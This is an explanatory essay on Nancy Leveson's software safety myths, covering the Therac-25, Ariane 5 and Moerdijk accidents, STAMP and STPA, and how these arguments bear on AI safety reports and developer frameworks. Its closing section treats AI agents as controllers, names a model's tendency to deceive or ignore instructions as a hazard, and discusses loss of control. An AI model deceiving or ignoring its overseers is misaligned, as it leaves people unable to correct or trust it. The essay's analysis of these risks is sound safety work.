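# Nancy Leveson's software safety myths and what they say about AI safety claims

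## The Therac-25 accidents and the seven myths of 1995

Nancy Leveson is a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT who works on the safety of software-controlled systems. In her textbook *Safeware* (1995), she listed seven common beliefs about software that she considers myths. Other writers have since used her arguments to challenge claims that AI systems are safe.

Leveson's field, system safety, grew out of the aviation and missile projects of the 1950s. According to *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a National Research Council report by a committee she chaired, those projects had become too expensive and destructive to keep relying on flying, crashing and then fixing. Engineers instead began to look for dangers before the first accident.

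Safety engineers use several ordinary words in narrow senses, which a remote-controlled garage door can illustrate. An accident, or loss, is an unplanned event that causes unacceptable harm, such as the door coming down on a child. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. A door that closes with nothing to stop it on contact is a hazard even when no child is nearby. Requirements, which engineers write before the code or apart from it, state what the software must and must not do. For example, the door must close when someone presses the button and must reverse when it touches anything. A failure is the inability of a component to meet its requirements, as when the motor burns out and the door doesn't move. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over a given time under given conditions, such as the chance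 that the door responds to every press of the button through one winter. Safety is the absence of accidents, and Leveson treats it as a property of a whole system in use, which here includes the door, the driveway and the family's habits.

### Six overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumours with radiation. Eleven went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses. A normal single dose is around 200 rads. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

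| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer that November, with a ruined hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, lower than the others | Survived with scarring and a minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose after five months |
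| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000, from a re-creation | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already terminally ill |

The Therac-25 had two treatment modes. For shallow tumours, it used electrons, which magnets spread into a broad, weak beam. For deep tumours, it fired an electron current about 100 times stronger at a target, which produced X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-ray beam and absorbed much of it. A turntable held the parts for each mode and had a third position, with only a mirror and a light, for lining up the patient. The basic hazard was that the strong beam could come on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

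Accelerators of the time had interlocks to guard against this, electromechanical devices that keep the beam off unless the parts are in position. The Therac-20, which AECL had built with the French company CGR, still had them, and its computer only made the machine more convenient to use, since the hardware could run without it. For the Therac-25, AECL chose not to duplicate all of these devices and relied on software for much of their function. A single programmer wrote that software over several years, starting from the code of the even earlier Therac-6. AECL's engineers also reused routines from the Therac-20, apparently without their quality assurance manager's knowledge.

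### Two faults in the code

The Tyler accidents began with a typing slip. Most treatments used X-rays, so the operator typed "x" out of habit, saw that she needed "e" for electrons, and quickly moved the cursor up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen. The program had already begun to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds, and because of a mistake in the code it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If she finished within the eight seconds, her correction could miss the routine that set the strength of the beam but still reach a separate routine that moved the turntable. The beam was then set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the software did not check that the two matched. This kind of fault is called a race condition, in which two activities run at once and the outcome depends on which finishes first.

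The console then showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had saturated the instruments that measured it. At the first Tyler accident, the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had done after many harmless stops, and the patient received a second dose of radiation. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. AECL's engineers spent a day running tests and could not reproduce the fault. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, reproduced it after the second accident by practising with the operator until he could edit the screen fast enough.

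An overflowing counter caused the second Yakima overdose. Before each treatment, the program ran a setup routine several hundred times while it waited for other events. Each pass added one to a variable, and the program checked the turntable's position only when that variable was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which holds only the numbers from 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. The operator pressed "set" at one of those moments, with the turntable still in the mirror position, and the full beam came on. AECL repaired the fault by giving the variable a fixed value instead of using it as a running count.

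Nobody knows which faults caused the other three accidents, though an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident.

The typing fault was already present in an earlier machine, the Therac-20. Students at the University of Chicago learned radiotherapy on one, and whenever a new class started, it blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, and then not for months. After news of the Tyler accidents spread, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the students' odd ways of editing the screen, and from there to the same bug. The bug killed two people in Texas, but it only blew fuses in Chicago because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and kept it off whenever the settings were wrong.

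### Four in a billion

In March 1983, more than two years before the first accident, AECL assessed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it, with a probability for each. The analysts gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ (one in a hundred billion) and "Computer selects wrong mode" 4 × 10⁻⁹ (four in a billion), without justifying either figure. They left out remaining programming errors, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them, and seem to have counted only faulty hardware and random disturbances as ways for the computer to go wrong. The two accidents at the Tyler clinic, which occurred within three weeks, were very close to the event rated at four in a billion.

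After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but it suspected one of the small switches that report the turntable's position and redesigned the arrangement. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000, while admitting to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner guess that someone had combined the failure probability of a switch, typically 10⁻⁵, with those of the other interlocks. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff suspected the machine and wrote to AECL, which answered that an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist later explained that they had not believed in a malfunction because of the claimed improvement in safety.

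Leveson (2017) says in *The Therac-25* that for every software accident she had studied in 30 years, someone had used a risk assessment to show that the accident could not occur. Because these cases include only systems that had accidents, they cannot show how often such assessments are right.

### The myths about cost and change

Computing Cases' *Software Safety Myths*, a teaching page on the Therac-25, reproduces the seven beliefs from *Safeware* in their original order. Only the last five concern reliability or safety. The first is that "the cost of computers is lower than that of analog or electromechanical devices." Leveson objects that this comparison leaves out maintenance. According to *Safeware*, the Space Shuttle's software came to about 800 kilobytes and cost about $100 million a year to maintain, or about $125 per byte. The Shuttle is an extreme case, because it could not fly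 without active control and no one had priced an analog version. Its figure shows how large maintenance costs can get, but not that computers usually cost more than the alternatives.

The next myth is that "Software is easy to change." Typing a change is easy, but making it without losing safety is hard, since a new error can stay hidden for years. Before the first Therac-25 was installed, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so AECL let them copy values with the return key instead of retyping them. That change contributed to several of the accidents. After the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman made the same point about the Shuttle in a passage that the National Research Council quotes. He argued that even small changes to one part of a program can introduce errors in another, so NASA's managers should not cut back on testing.

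### The myths about reliability and safety

The claim that "Computers provide greater reliability than the devices they replace" is partly true, because programs don't wear out as relays do. But programs have design errors, which Leveson and Turner consider much harder to find than hardware faults and harder to build protection against. The National Research Council reports that from 1981 on, engineers found 16 errors in released versions of the Shuttle's software that could have destroyed the vehicle or killed the crew. Eight were in code that flew. None of those eight was triggered in flight, but 12 less serious errors were, and three of those threatened the mission. Orr (2015) estimates that about 55 more potentially fatal errors had been found before the first launch.

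All this comes from software that was close to the best of its day. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Leveson praises the Shuttle's software for its extraordinarily low level of errors in flight. A count of errors can't show how the older devices would have performed, but it does refute the idea that enough care and money will eliminate all deadly errors.

Most of Leveson's later work centers on the fourth belief, "Increasing software reliability will increase safety". She argues that in most accidents involving software, the program did what its requirements called for, but the requirements were wrong or the parts interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. Making the program follow the same requirements more faithfully would not prevent such accidents.

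She also denies that "Testing software and formal verification of software can remove all the errors." Tests miss errors that depend on rare timing. The Therac-25 had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals, and Ed Miller, an FDA official, concluded that testing was unlikely to catch every fault that appears only when an operator acts within a few seconds. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program satisfies its written specification, cannot show whether the specification is right. A similar problem occurred when the Shuttle Endeavour was closing in on an Intelsat satellite. A routine could not produce an answer when the crew needed it, because its variables had too little numerical precision. The requirements had specified this low precision, and the code had passed every preflight test.

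The Therac machines are evidence against the myth that "Reusing software increases safety." People trust old code because it has been used heavily, but that use took place in another system, which in Chicago included the circuits that caught the bug. Leveson argues that reuse can even lower safety because it makes people complacent. She and Turner suggest that rewriting the whole program to get a clean and simple design may often be safer.

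The last myth is "Computers reduce risk over mechanical systems." Leveson grants that computers remove some hazards, but says they introduce others that are more pervasive and harder to find. They let engineers build processes too complex and tightly coupled to control in any other way, and they leave operators dependent on what a screen shows. In 1985 the autopilot of a China Airlines jet kept correcting for a loss of engine power, and the crew found out only when it could correct no further. Similarly, the operator at Tyler in March 1986 was outside a shielded room, with the video display unplugged and the audio monitor broken, looking at a reading that was far too low. Even so, Leveson and Turner call it overly pessimistic to conclude that dangerous machines should do without software.

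The seven myths do not include the belief that software does not fail, though it might seem to belong among them. Leveson discusses it under overconfidence in software in *Medical Devices* (1995), the appendix to *Safeware* on the Therac-25. She writes that people outside the software profession feel that software "will not or cannot fail", and blames this feeling for complacency and too much reliance on the computer. In 2017 she found the belief still widespread, and described hardware engineers so sure of software that they removed the physical protection that had been standard before it.

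## Why reliable software can still be unsafe

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in June 1996, less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software had worked well on the previous model, Ariane 4. One routine aligned the navigation platform before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards, as a precaution for Ariane 4 countdowns that stopped in the last few seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so during those 40 seconds a number in the routine became too large for the memory reserved for it.

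In lecture slides, Easterbrook (2005) explains the decisions that led to the accident. The engineers had left out code to handle this overflow because they wanted to keep the processor's workload below 80 percent, and their analysis showed that the overflow was physically impossible on Ariane 4. They didn't adapt the software for Ariane 5 because they thought it unwise to change something that worked. They had also designed the navigation unit to shut down after an error and hand over to a backup, since they assumed errors would come from random hardware faults. The backup contained the same software, so it shut down too. The main computer then processed diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket veered off course.

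The navigation units on Ariane 5 stopped working, but when NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, every part seems to have worked as specified. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, explains that the lander's leg sensors normally produced false signals as the legs unfolded during the descent. The programmers knew only that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, so the software shut off the engines too early and the lander crashed. Nobody had written into the requirements that the sensors could give false signals, or that the software should ignore them above 40 metres. The lander sent no data on its way down, so this is the investigators' best explanation.

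Leveson uses the term "component interaction accident" for an accident in which every part works as specified but the combination is unsafe. She thinks such accidents are becoming more common as systems grow too complex for their designers to foresee every interaction.

### The seven assumptions

In 1995, Leveson had listed myths about software. Chapter 2 of the 2011 book is about accidents in general and lists seven "assumptions", most of which have no counterpart among the myths. Leveson grants that each contains some truth and that many held for older, simpler systems. She offers a replacement for each. Five of them need only a line here:

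- Accidents come from chains of directly related events. Leveson sees them as complex processes that involve whole organisations.
- Probabilistic risk analysis is the best way to assess and communicate risk. She suggests that other ways may be better.
- Operators cause most accidents, so rewards and punishments will prevent them. She would change the environment in which the operators work.
- Major accidents happen when random events coincide. She argues that systems drift towards higher risk in ways that engineers can predict and prevent.
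- People must assign blame to learn from accidents. She calls blame "the enemy of safety".

The other two concern reliability. Assumption 1 is that increasing the reliability of systems or components increases safety, and that accidents will not occur if nothing fails. Leveson replaces this with "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

The Mars lander shows why reliable parts aren't enough to make a system safe. People's reasonable decisions can also combine to cause an accident. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Those who had planned the harbour, the ship, its cargo and its timetable had each made decisions that made sense given what they knew, without knowing how their decisions would interact.

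A system can also be safe but unreliable. A garage door that often fails to close is unreliable, but it won't hurt anyone by staying open. Engineers use this when they design fail-safe machines, which go into a harmless state when something breaks. People who ignore their instructions are also unreliable, but they have sometimes prevented accidents by doing so. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of the operators' major mistakes was following the utility's procedures.

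A system can be reliable as a whole and still be unsafe. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that reliably makes chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. She separates the plant's mission, which is to produce chemicals, from constraints on how it may do so. Whether the plant counts as reliable is partly a matter of definition, because if the owners write "release nothing toxic" into the requirements, the leaking plant becomes unreliable as well as unsafe. Her argument then depends on how hard it is to write down every such constraint in advance.

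Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage can be worse. The best protections against setting off a nuclear bomb by accident also make it less likely to go off when its owners want it to. Safety requirements can also conflict with each other. Train doors must stay shut unless the train is stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

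A system can be safe without being reliable only if it has a harmless state to fall back on. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so some of its parts have to keep working. In her 2026 article, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson still counts component failures among the things that engineers must control.

In 2020, Leveson made much of this argument by rebutting a set of misconceptions. One is that software itself can be unsafe. She objects that software is an abstraction, which cannot burn or explode and can only send signals to something that can. Another is that reliable systems are safe. A gun that may harm nobody when fired in an empty desert is deadly in a crowded shopping mall, even though it works equally well in both places. She also rejects the idea that engineers can assess the safety of software in isolation. Knowing that a valve's sharp edges may cut someone doesn't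 help engineers work out whether the valve could contribute to a release of radiation.

Leveson's point about burning and exploding applies better to software that controls machines than to banking software. The 2011 book also counts financial and information losses as accidents, and these need no release of energy. Those losses still depend on context, since a program that deletes old records may be useful in one office and disastrous in another.

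### How correct software causes harm

Assumption 5 is "Highly reliable software is safe." Leveson begins her answer by describing software as the design of a machine, separated from the physical machine. A computer that runs instructions for an autopilot in effect becomes an autopilot. But the person who writes those instructions usually knows about software and not about autopilots, and has to rely on what an autopilot expert has explained. Leveson considers this extra step the source of the most serious problems with software. She lists three ways in which software can be reliable and correct and still be unsafe:

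- The software follows its requirements, but the behaviour they call for is unsafe in the wider system. The Mars lander's engines shut off on a signal from the legs, as specified.
- The requirements leave out something that safety depends on. At a British chemical plant, nobody told the programmers that the water valve had to open before the catalyst valve, and they apparently thought that the order didn't matter.
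- The software does something unsafe that goes beyond what the requirements specify.

Leveson borrows a strict test of completeness from her former student Matt Jaffe. Requirements are complete if they are enough to distinguish the desired program's behaviour from that of any undesired program. Requirements can easily fail this test when engineers misjudge the conditions the software will face. One F-18 fighter crashed after a mechanical fault made inputs arrive faster than its software could handle. Another got into a position in the air that its engineers had assumed was impossible.

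Leveson traces many of these gaps to the "curse of flexibility". Physical materials limit how complicated a mechanical device can get, which forces some discipline on its designers. Software has few such limits, so engineers can easily build a program so complicated that nobody can determine how it will behave under all conditions. Unlike an overloaded beam, such a program may show no sign that its designers have gone too far.

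### The errors in Voyager and Galileo

Leveson cites data from Lutz (1993), *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, which examined 387 errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz classed 209 of these as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the mistake likely.

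In about half of the safety-related errors, the program contained the right function but performed it incorrectly. In others, it lacked an operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or had the wrong value for a limit. Most of these faults arose because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind. Other errors involved the software's connections with other parts of the spacecraft and came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. Errors that did not affect safety more often originated in the design phase.

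Leveson concludes that the safety-related errors did not involve mistakes in coding the documented requirements. This is somewhat too simple, because a programmer who misunderstands a sound requirement also writes code that violates it. Lutz traces such an error to the misunderstanding, while another analyst might call it a coding mistake. Lutz's data also come from only two projects and cover errors that engineers caught before flight, not accidents. Earlier tests of individual modules had probably removed many simple coding mistakes, which would make requirements problems a larger share of the remaining errors.

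### Two meanings of "fail"

In 2017, Leveson wrote that many people falsely believe software doesn't fail. In 2026, she wrote that software does not "fail" unless the underlying computer hardware fails. She uses "fail" in a different sense each time, so the two statements don't contradict each other.

Software plainly fails in the everyday sense of going wrong, and engineers who believe otherwise may remove the physical safeguards that would catch its errors, as AECL did with the Therac-25. In the narrower sense, a part fails when it breaks or wears out, as a relay does when its contacts burn through. A program can't wear out, because it is a design. Leveson also made this point in the 2017 article, where she wrote that "the design itself doesn't fail".

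Software doesn't wear out, but it can still be dangerous, and the usual remedies for worn parts don't help. A second relay will probably still work when the first burns out, but Ariane 5's backup contained the same mistake as the main unit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) also disputes the idea that software fails randomly the way hardware does. Chance can still determine when an error that is always in the code does harm. In the second Yakima overdose, the operator happened to press a button on the one pass in 256 when the Therac-25 skipped its check.

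Software that goes wrong also tends to keep running. New Space Economy, a trade website, reports that in a set of past aerospace incidents, software produced the wrong output in 85 percent and crashed or produced no output in only 15 percent. A backup that takes over only when the main program stops would not have helped in most of those incidents.

The 2026 sentence is still too strong by Leveson's own definition of failure. In 2011, she defined it as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as specified in its requirements. By that standard, a program fails whenever a coding error makes it violate its requirements, even if the hardware works perfectly. Elsewhere in the 2026 article, she says only that computers do not fail "in the same way" as electromechanical parts, which is easier to defend.

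### Are the requirements really to blame?

In 1986, ten years before the Ariane 5 failure, Leveson wrote that "most accidents involving software are due to errors in the software requirements specification". In 2011 she said this of nearly all serious software accidents in the previous twenty years, and in 2020 of virtually all. She added in 2020 that none of the hundreds of accidents she had seen involved faulty implementation of requirements that were correct, complete and safe. By 2026 she had returned to the weaker claim of "most losses".

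The Therac-25 is a difficult case for the stronger versions of the claim that reliable software can still be unsafe. Its overflowing counter was a coding fault, and better coding would have prevented the second Yakima overdose.

Security breaches are another problem, since many begin with ordinary coding errors. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let outsiders read the memory of web servers. The published standard required programs to discard messages whose stated length was too large, but the OpenSSL code failed to check the length. Leveson can't easily treat such cases as a separate subject, because she says that her methods cover deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

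Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures* (2006), accept that requirements matter but warn against using them as a "catch-all" cause. They see hindsight bias in this practice, because after an accident an investigator can nearly always say that the engineers would have prevented it if they had known of the danger, and so must have missed a requirement. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (2004), point out that engineers keep learning about the requirements of complicated systems after putting them into use. An investigator can therefore usually find a missing requirement.

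Counts of causes vary with the categories people use. Johnson and Holloway cite a study of control system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which attributed 40 percent to requirements, 26 percent to hardware, 11 percent to software bugs and the rest to maintenance and use. Requirements make up nearly four fifths of the incidents attributed to either requirements or bugs, which supports "most" but not "virtually all". Studies of bug reports, rather than incidents, found smaller shares. Otto Vinter attributed 24 percent of over 1,000 reports from seven projects to requirements, and Boris Beizer had earlier attributed only 8 percent of more than 16,000. Johnson and Holloway say the gap arises because Vinter sorted bugs into nine main categories and Beizer into several dozen.

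They also describe an engine that shut down on a Boeing 717 over Tasmania in 2002. Its electronic controller had two channels, so that one could take over if the other failed. One channel apparently shut down because of errors in unused memory, and the other because of cracked solder joints. The crew landed safely on the remaining engine. An investigator could call the memory problem a requirements error, since the software should have tolerated it. But an investigation focused on requirements might have overlooked that both channels used the same type of resistor, whose solder joints could crack under repeated heating and cooling.

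Leveson's book supports a similar objection. She argues that choosing one "root cause" from a chain of events is arbitrary, because an investigator can always go further back. Requirements come early in a project, so someone who traces a coding error far enough will often reach them. The records may not settle the matter either. In a paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson complains that several investigators implicated the software but never looked into how its developers had made it.

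Her writings suggest how she might reply. In 2017 she criticised the Therac-25 for lacking independent checks that it was operating correctly, like those in the Therac-20's hardware. A requirement for an independent check on the beam and turntable could have protected patients from the two known coding faults and from undiscovered ones. In the 2011 book she agrees with the safety researcher William Haddon that engineers should choose the measures that will prevent the most harm, whatever the relative importance of the causes. On this view, it doesn't much matter whether a fault counts as a bug or a bad requirement, as long as better requirements would have prevented the accident.

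That is good advice about prevention, but it makes the claim about causes almost impossible to test. If complete requirements must exclude every undesired program, probably no real project has had them, and no accident could count as evidence against the claim. The claim also doesn't justify Leveson's view that reducing coding errors will have little impact on safety. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record, although they say there is little evidence on whether its standards work. If careful programming has already removed most dangerous bugs from aircraft, requirements errors will cause most of the remaining accidents.

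### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, an accident model that attributes losses to inadequate control over a system's behaviour, whether or not any part breaks. Its basic unit is a loop in which a controller, either a person or a computer, acts on a physical process and receives feedback about the result. The controller chooses each action using a process model, which represents the current state of the process. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, and a computer's may be the values of some variables. If the process model is wrong, an action that is reasonable given that model can be dangerous.

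In 2026, Leveson applied this to an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Workers had replaced the catalyst pellets in a reactor and were warming it up with a liquid called ethylbenzene. One constraint was that the pressure had to stay within safe limits. The loop went wrong as follows:

| Part of the loop | At Moerdijk |
|---|---|
| Controller | The operators, with little help from a computer system set up for normal running |
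| Process model | They believed that the catalyst could not react with ethylbenzene, that the alarms were normal, and that the reactor was warming too slowly |
| Control action | They added heat |
| Controlled process | The catalyst and ethylbenzene reacted, producing gas and raising the pressure |
| Feedback | The reactor had too few sensors to detect hotspots, and the operators could not see how fast the temperature was rising |

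The feedback didn't correct the operators' mistaken beliefs, so they added more heat and the reaction sped up. Meanwhile, an automatic device closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. It was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas in the reactor. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded even though all of these safety devices had worked as designed.

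Such a loop is easier to draw after an explosion than before one. Leveson's method for drawing it beforehand is STPA. Analysts take each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. Adding heat, for example, is unsafe when the reactor is already too hot. They then look for ways this could happen, such as a missing temperature reading or a mistaken belief. Leveson says there have been very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP, the older method common in the chemical industry.

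At Moerdijk, the analysts would have had to question the designers' and operators' belief that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests.

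## The reliability argument applied to AI models

In slides for a May 2024 talk, Leveson argues that probabilistic risk assessment doesn't suit highly automated systems that depend heavily on software, because their parts interact too closely (AVIATE, 2024). The method combines the failure probabilities of components into an estimate of accident risk. She cites two scientific evaluations in which its results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

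Other writers who draw on her books have applied her arguments to AI models, and she may not agree with everything they say.

### Dobbe's lessons

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe turned the seven assumptions from Leveson's 2011 book into lessons for AI. He illustrates the lesson on reliability with predictive policing, an example from a 2020 paper he wrote with Deborah Raji. Engineers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a test for bias, but police officers still decide how to act on those outputs. If they already over-police some neighbourhoods, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. Raji and Dobbe conclude that nobody can explain or prevent such harm by looking at the model alone.

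Dobbe also discusses a May 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road and the Tesla's driver died. US investigators found that the car's software could not identify the lorry and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe would either make the vision system detect such predictable obstacles or restrict it to situations where its mistakes can't create a hazard. Better detection would make the component more reliable, so his own example allows for substantial work on component reliability.

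In January 2025, 96 experts published the first *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had initiated at a 2023 summit. It covered general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks and other companies build into many products. Within about a week, Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, accusing the experts of mistaking model reliability for safety.

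He bases this charge on their statement that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe actions". That is weak evidence, because "reliably" describes the safeguard, and the sentence doesn't imply that a reliable model is a safe one. The experts' glossary supports him better. They defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and a system as models plus parts such as interfaces and filters, which did not include users. These definitions make it hard to describe an accident that happens because a nurse misreads a chatbot's correct answer, or to consider training the nurse as a remedy.

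Dobbe gives two examples to show that reliability and safety are different. Face recognition keeps getting more accurate, which lets people who want to persecute a group do so more reliably. Weather models often make mistakes, but aviation copes with them because crews get live measurements and pilots know how to respond to sudden changes.

The experts could accept the face-recognition example without changing much, since they already listed malicious use among their main categories of risk. The weather example is more useful because it shows that an unreliable model is tolerable when people have another source of information, as pilots do with live measurements. If those measurements came from the same model as the forecast, the same error rate would be much more dangerous.

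### Is "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron?

Dobbe argues that engineers can state safety goals only for a whole system in a particular setting, and must derive the model's requirements from those goals. Because a general-purpose model has no particular setting, he concludes that nobody can claim it is safe. He adds that such models are so complex and hard to inspect that they are the extreme case of what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. He would build simpler models for many safety-critical uses.

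This argument conflates being unable to call a model safe with the model being unsafe. If a claim that a model is safe means nothing without a setting, a claim that it is unsafe means nothing either. Dobbe nevertheless says that general-purpose AI systems are "in some ways" fundamentally unsafe, but he needs the separate argument about complexity to support that. Once a particular hospital installs the model for a particular job, the setting is no longer missing. Engineers can then analyse that system, though they may not understand the model well enough to finish the analysis.

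*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses Dobbe's criticism. This edition's glossary distinguishes reliability from safety. It defines reliability as consistent performance of an intended function under the conditions the system's designers had in mind, and a safe system as one that is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". The report also lists STPA, Leveson's hazard analysis method, among the ways to analyse risk. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of this edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who has written with him on hazard analysis, was one of its core writers.

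However, Bengio and colleagues still leave users out of their definition of an AI system. Their definition of safety names only misuse and malfunction as sources of harm. A component interaction accident, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, can happen without either, so a strict reading of the definition leaves out the kind of accident that worries Leveson most. A generous reading could include such accidents, because Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and nobody intended the lander to crash.

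### A model that did what its developers asked

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the criticism to the evidence that AI developers usually offer. (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart.) Benchmark results describe a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, alignment results describe how well its behaviour matches what people want, and red-team results describe what testers could provoke it to do. Kroll and colleagues regard all of these as facts about a component. They consider good results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety, even when one large model does most of a system's work.

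In their account, a safety claim means that no loss will follow from any foreseen state of the system and its surroundings. They distinguish this from risk management, which accepts a small enough probability of loss. Few systems could meet this standard, and even then the claim depends on how well the analysts foresaw the possible states.

Their best example is an algorithm that American health-care organisations used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But the health-care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, because of long-standing inequalities. The developers had worried about bias but failed to see that predicting cost would produce it.

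Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). Black and white patients with the same score later cost about the same, so the algorithm worked as its developers had specified. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

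In Leveson's terms, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were wrong. Better cost predictions would not have helped. Yet the researchers discovered the problem by comparing the model's scores with patients' health records, and they tried to fix it by changing the model. When they trained it to predict a mixture of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84 percent. Recognizing that cost was a bad stand-in for need required thinking about the health-care system, but ordinary work on the component then fixed most of the problem.

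Kroll and colleagues put more weight on organisations. They ask what use a bias benchmark is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. They offer site reliability engineering, which Google and other companies use to keep their services running, as a model of better practice. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and when a service has used up that allowance, new features have to wait. Engineers can then delay a launch without having to argue for the delay each time.

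This precedent comes from a discipline devoted to reliability, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that it accepts a chosen amount of failure. The discipline works partly because an outage hurts the company that causes it. A company doesn't suffer in the same way when its algorithm overlooks sick patients, and Kroll and colleagues expect that outside pressure, such as regulation, may be needed in such cases.

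### What developers' own thresholds cover

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out when they will treat a model as dangerous and what they will do then. Bengio and colleagues summarise several from 2025. OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and then requires security controls and safeguards. Anthropic's policy at the time assigned models with "substantially increased catastrophic misuse risk" to a level called ASL-3, which carried stricter security and deployment standards.

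Both thresholds are based mainly on what the model can do, but whether a model amplifies an existing pathway to harm also depends on what attackers can already do without it. The safeguards extend further beyond the model, since developers also vet users, restrict access and monitor for abuse. Dobbe's criticism that AI safety covers only models therefore doesn't quite fit these documents.

But both thresholds describe the developer's own service and cover a short list of extreme dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They don't cover whether a hospital that builds on the model will catch a wrong dose. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. Even that figure only measures answers, and the number of patients harmed would depend on who reads them and what those readers check before acting.

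Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined the organisational side of such frameworks. They combined published frameworks, other company documents and laws into a description of a generic AI company, then looked for missing parts in its control loops. The sources described monitoring and access controls in some detail but were much vaguer about who sets and updates the policies behind those controls. The documents named someone who could widen a model's deployment but nobody who could narrow it. Companies may well have filled these gaps internally, but an outsider can't verify that from what they publish.

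### When the model is the controller

An AI agent with permission to change a company's software is more like the operators at Moerdijk than like a valve or another part that only follows commands, which is what the word "component" suggests. The agent forms a picture of the situation, chooses an action and sees what happens. That makes it a controller in STAMP, Leveson's accident model. Analysts using her method examine how a controller makes decisions and what it gets wrong about the world. A model's tendency to deceive or to ignore instructions is therefore a possible cause of hazards wherever someone gives the model authority.

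Bengio and colleagues make a compatible point about severe loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. They think this would require three things: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. The first two are mostly properties of the model. A developer can reduce a harmful propensity for every customer at once, which no customer can do by redesigning a single workplace.

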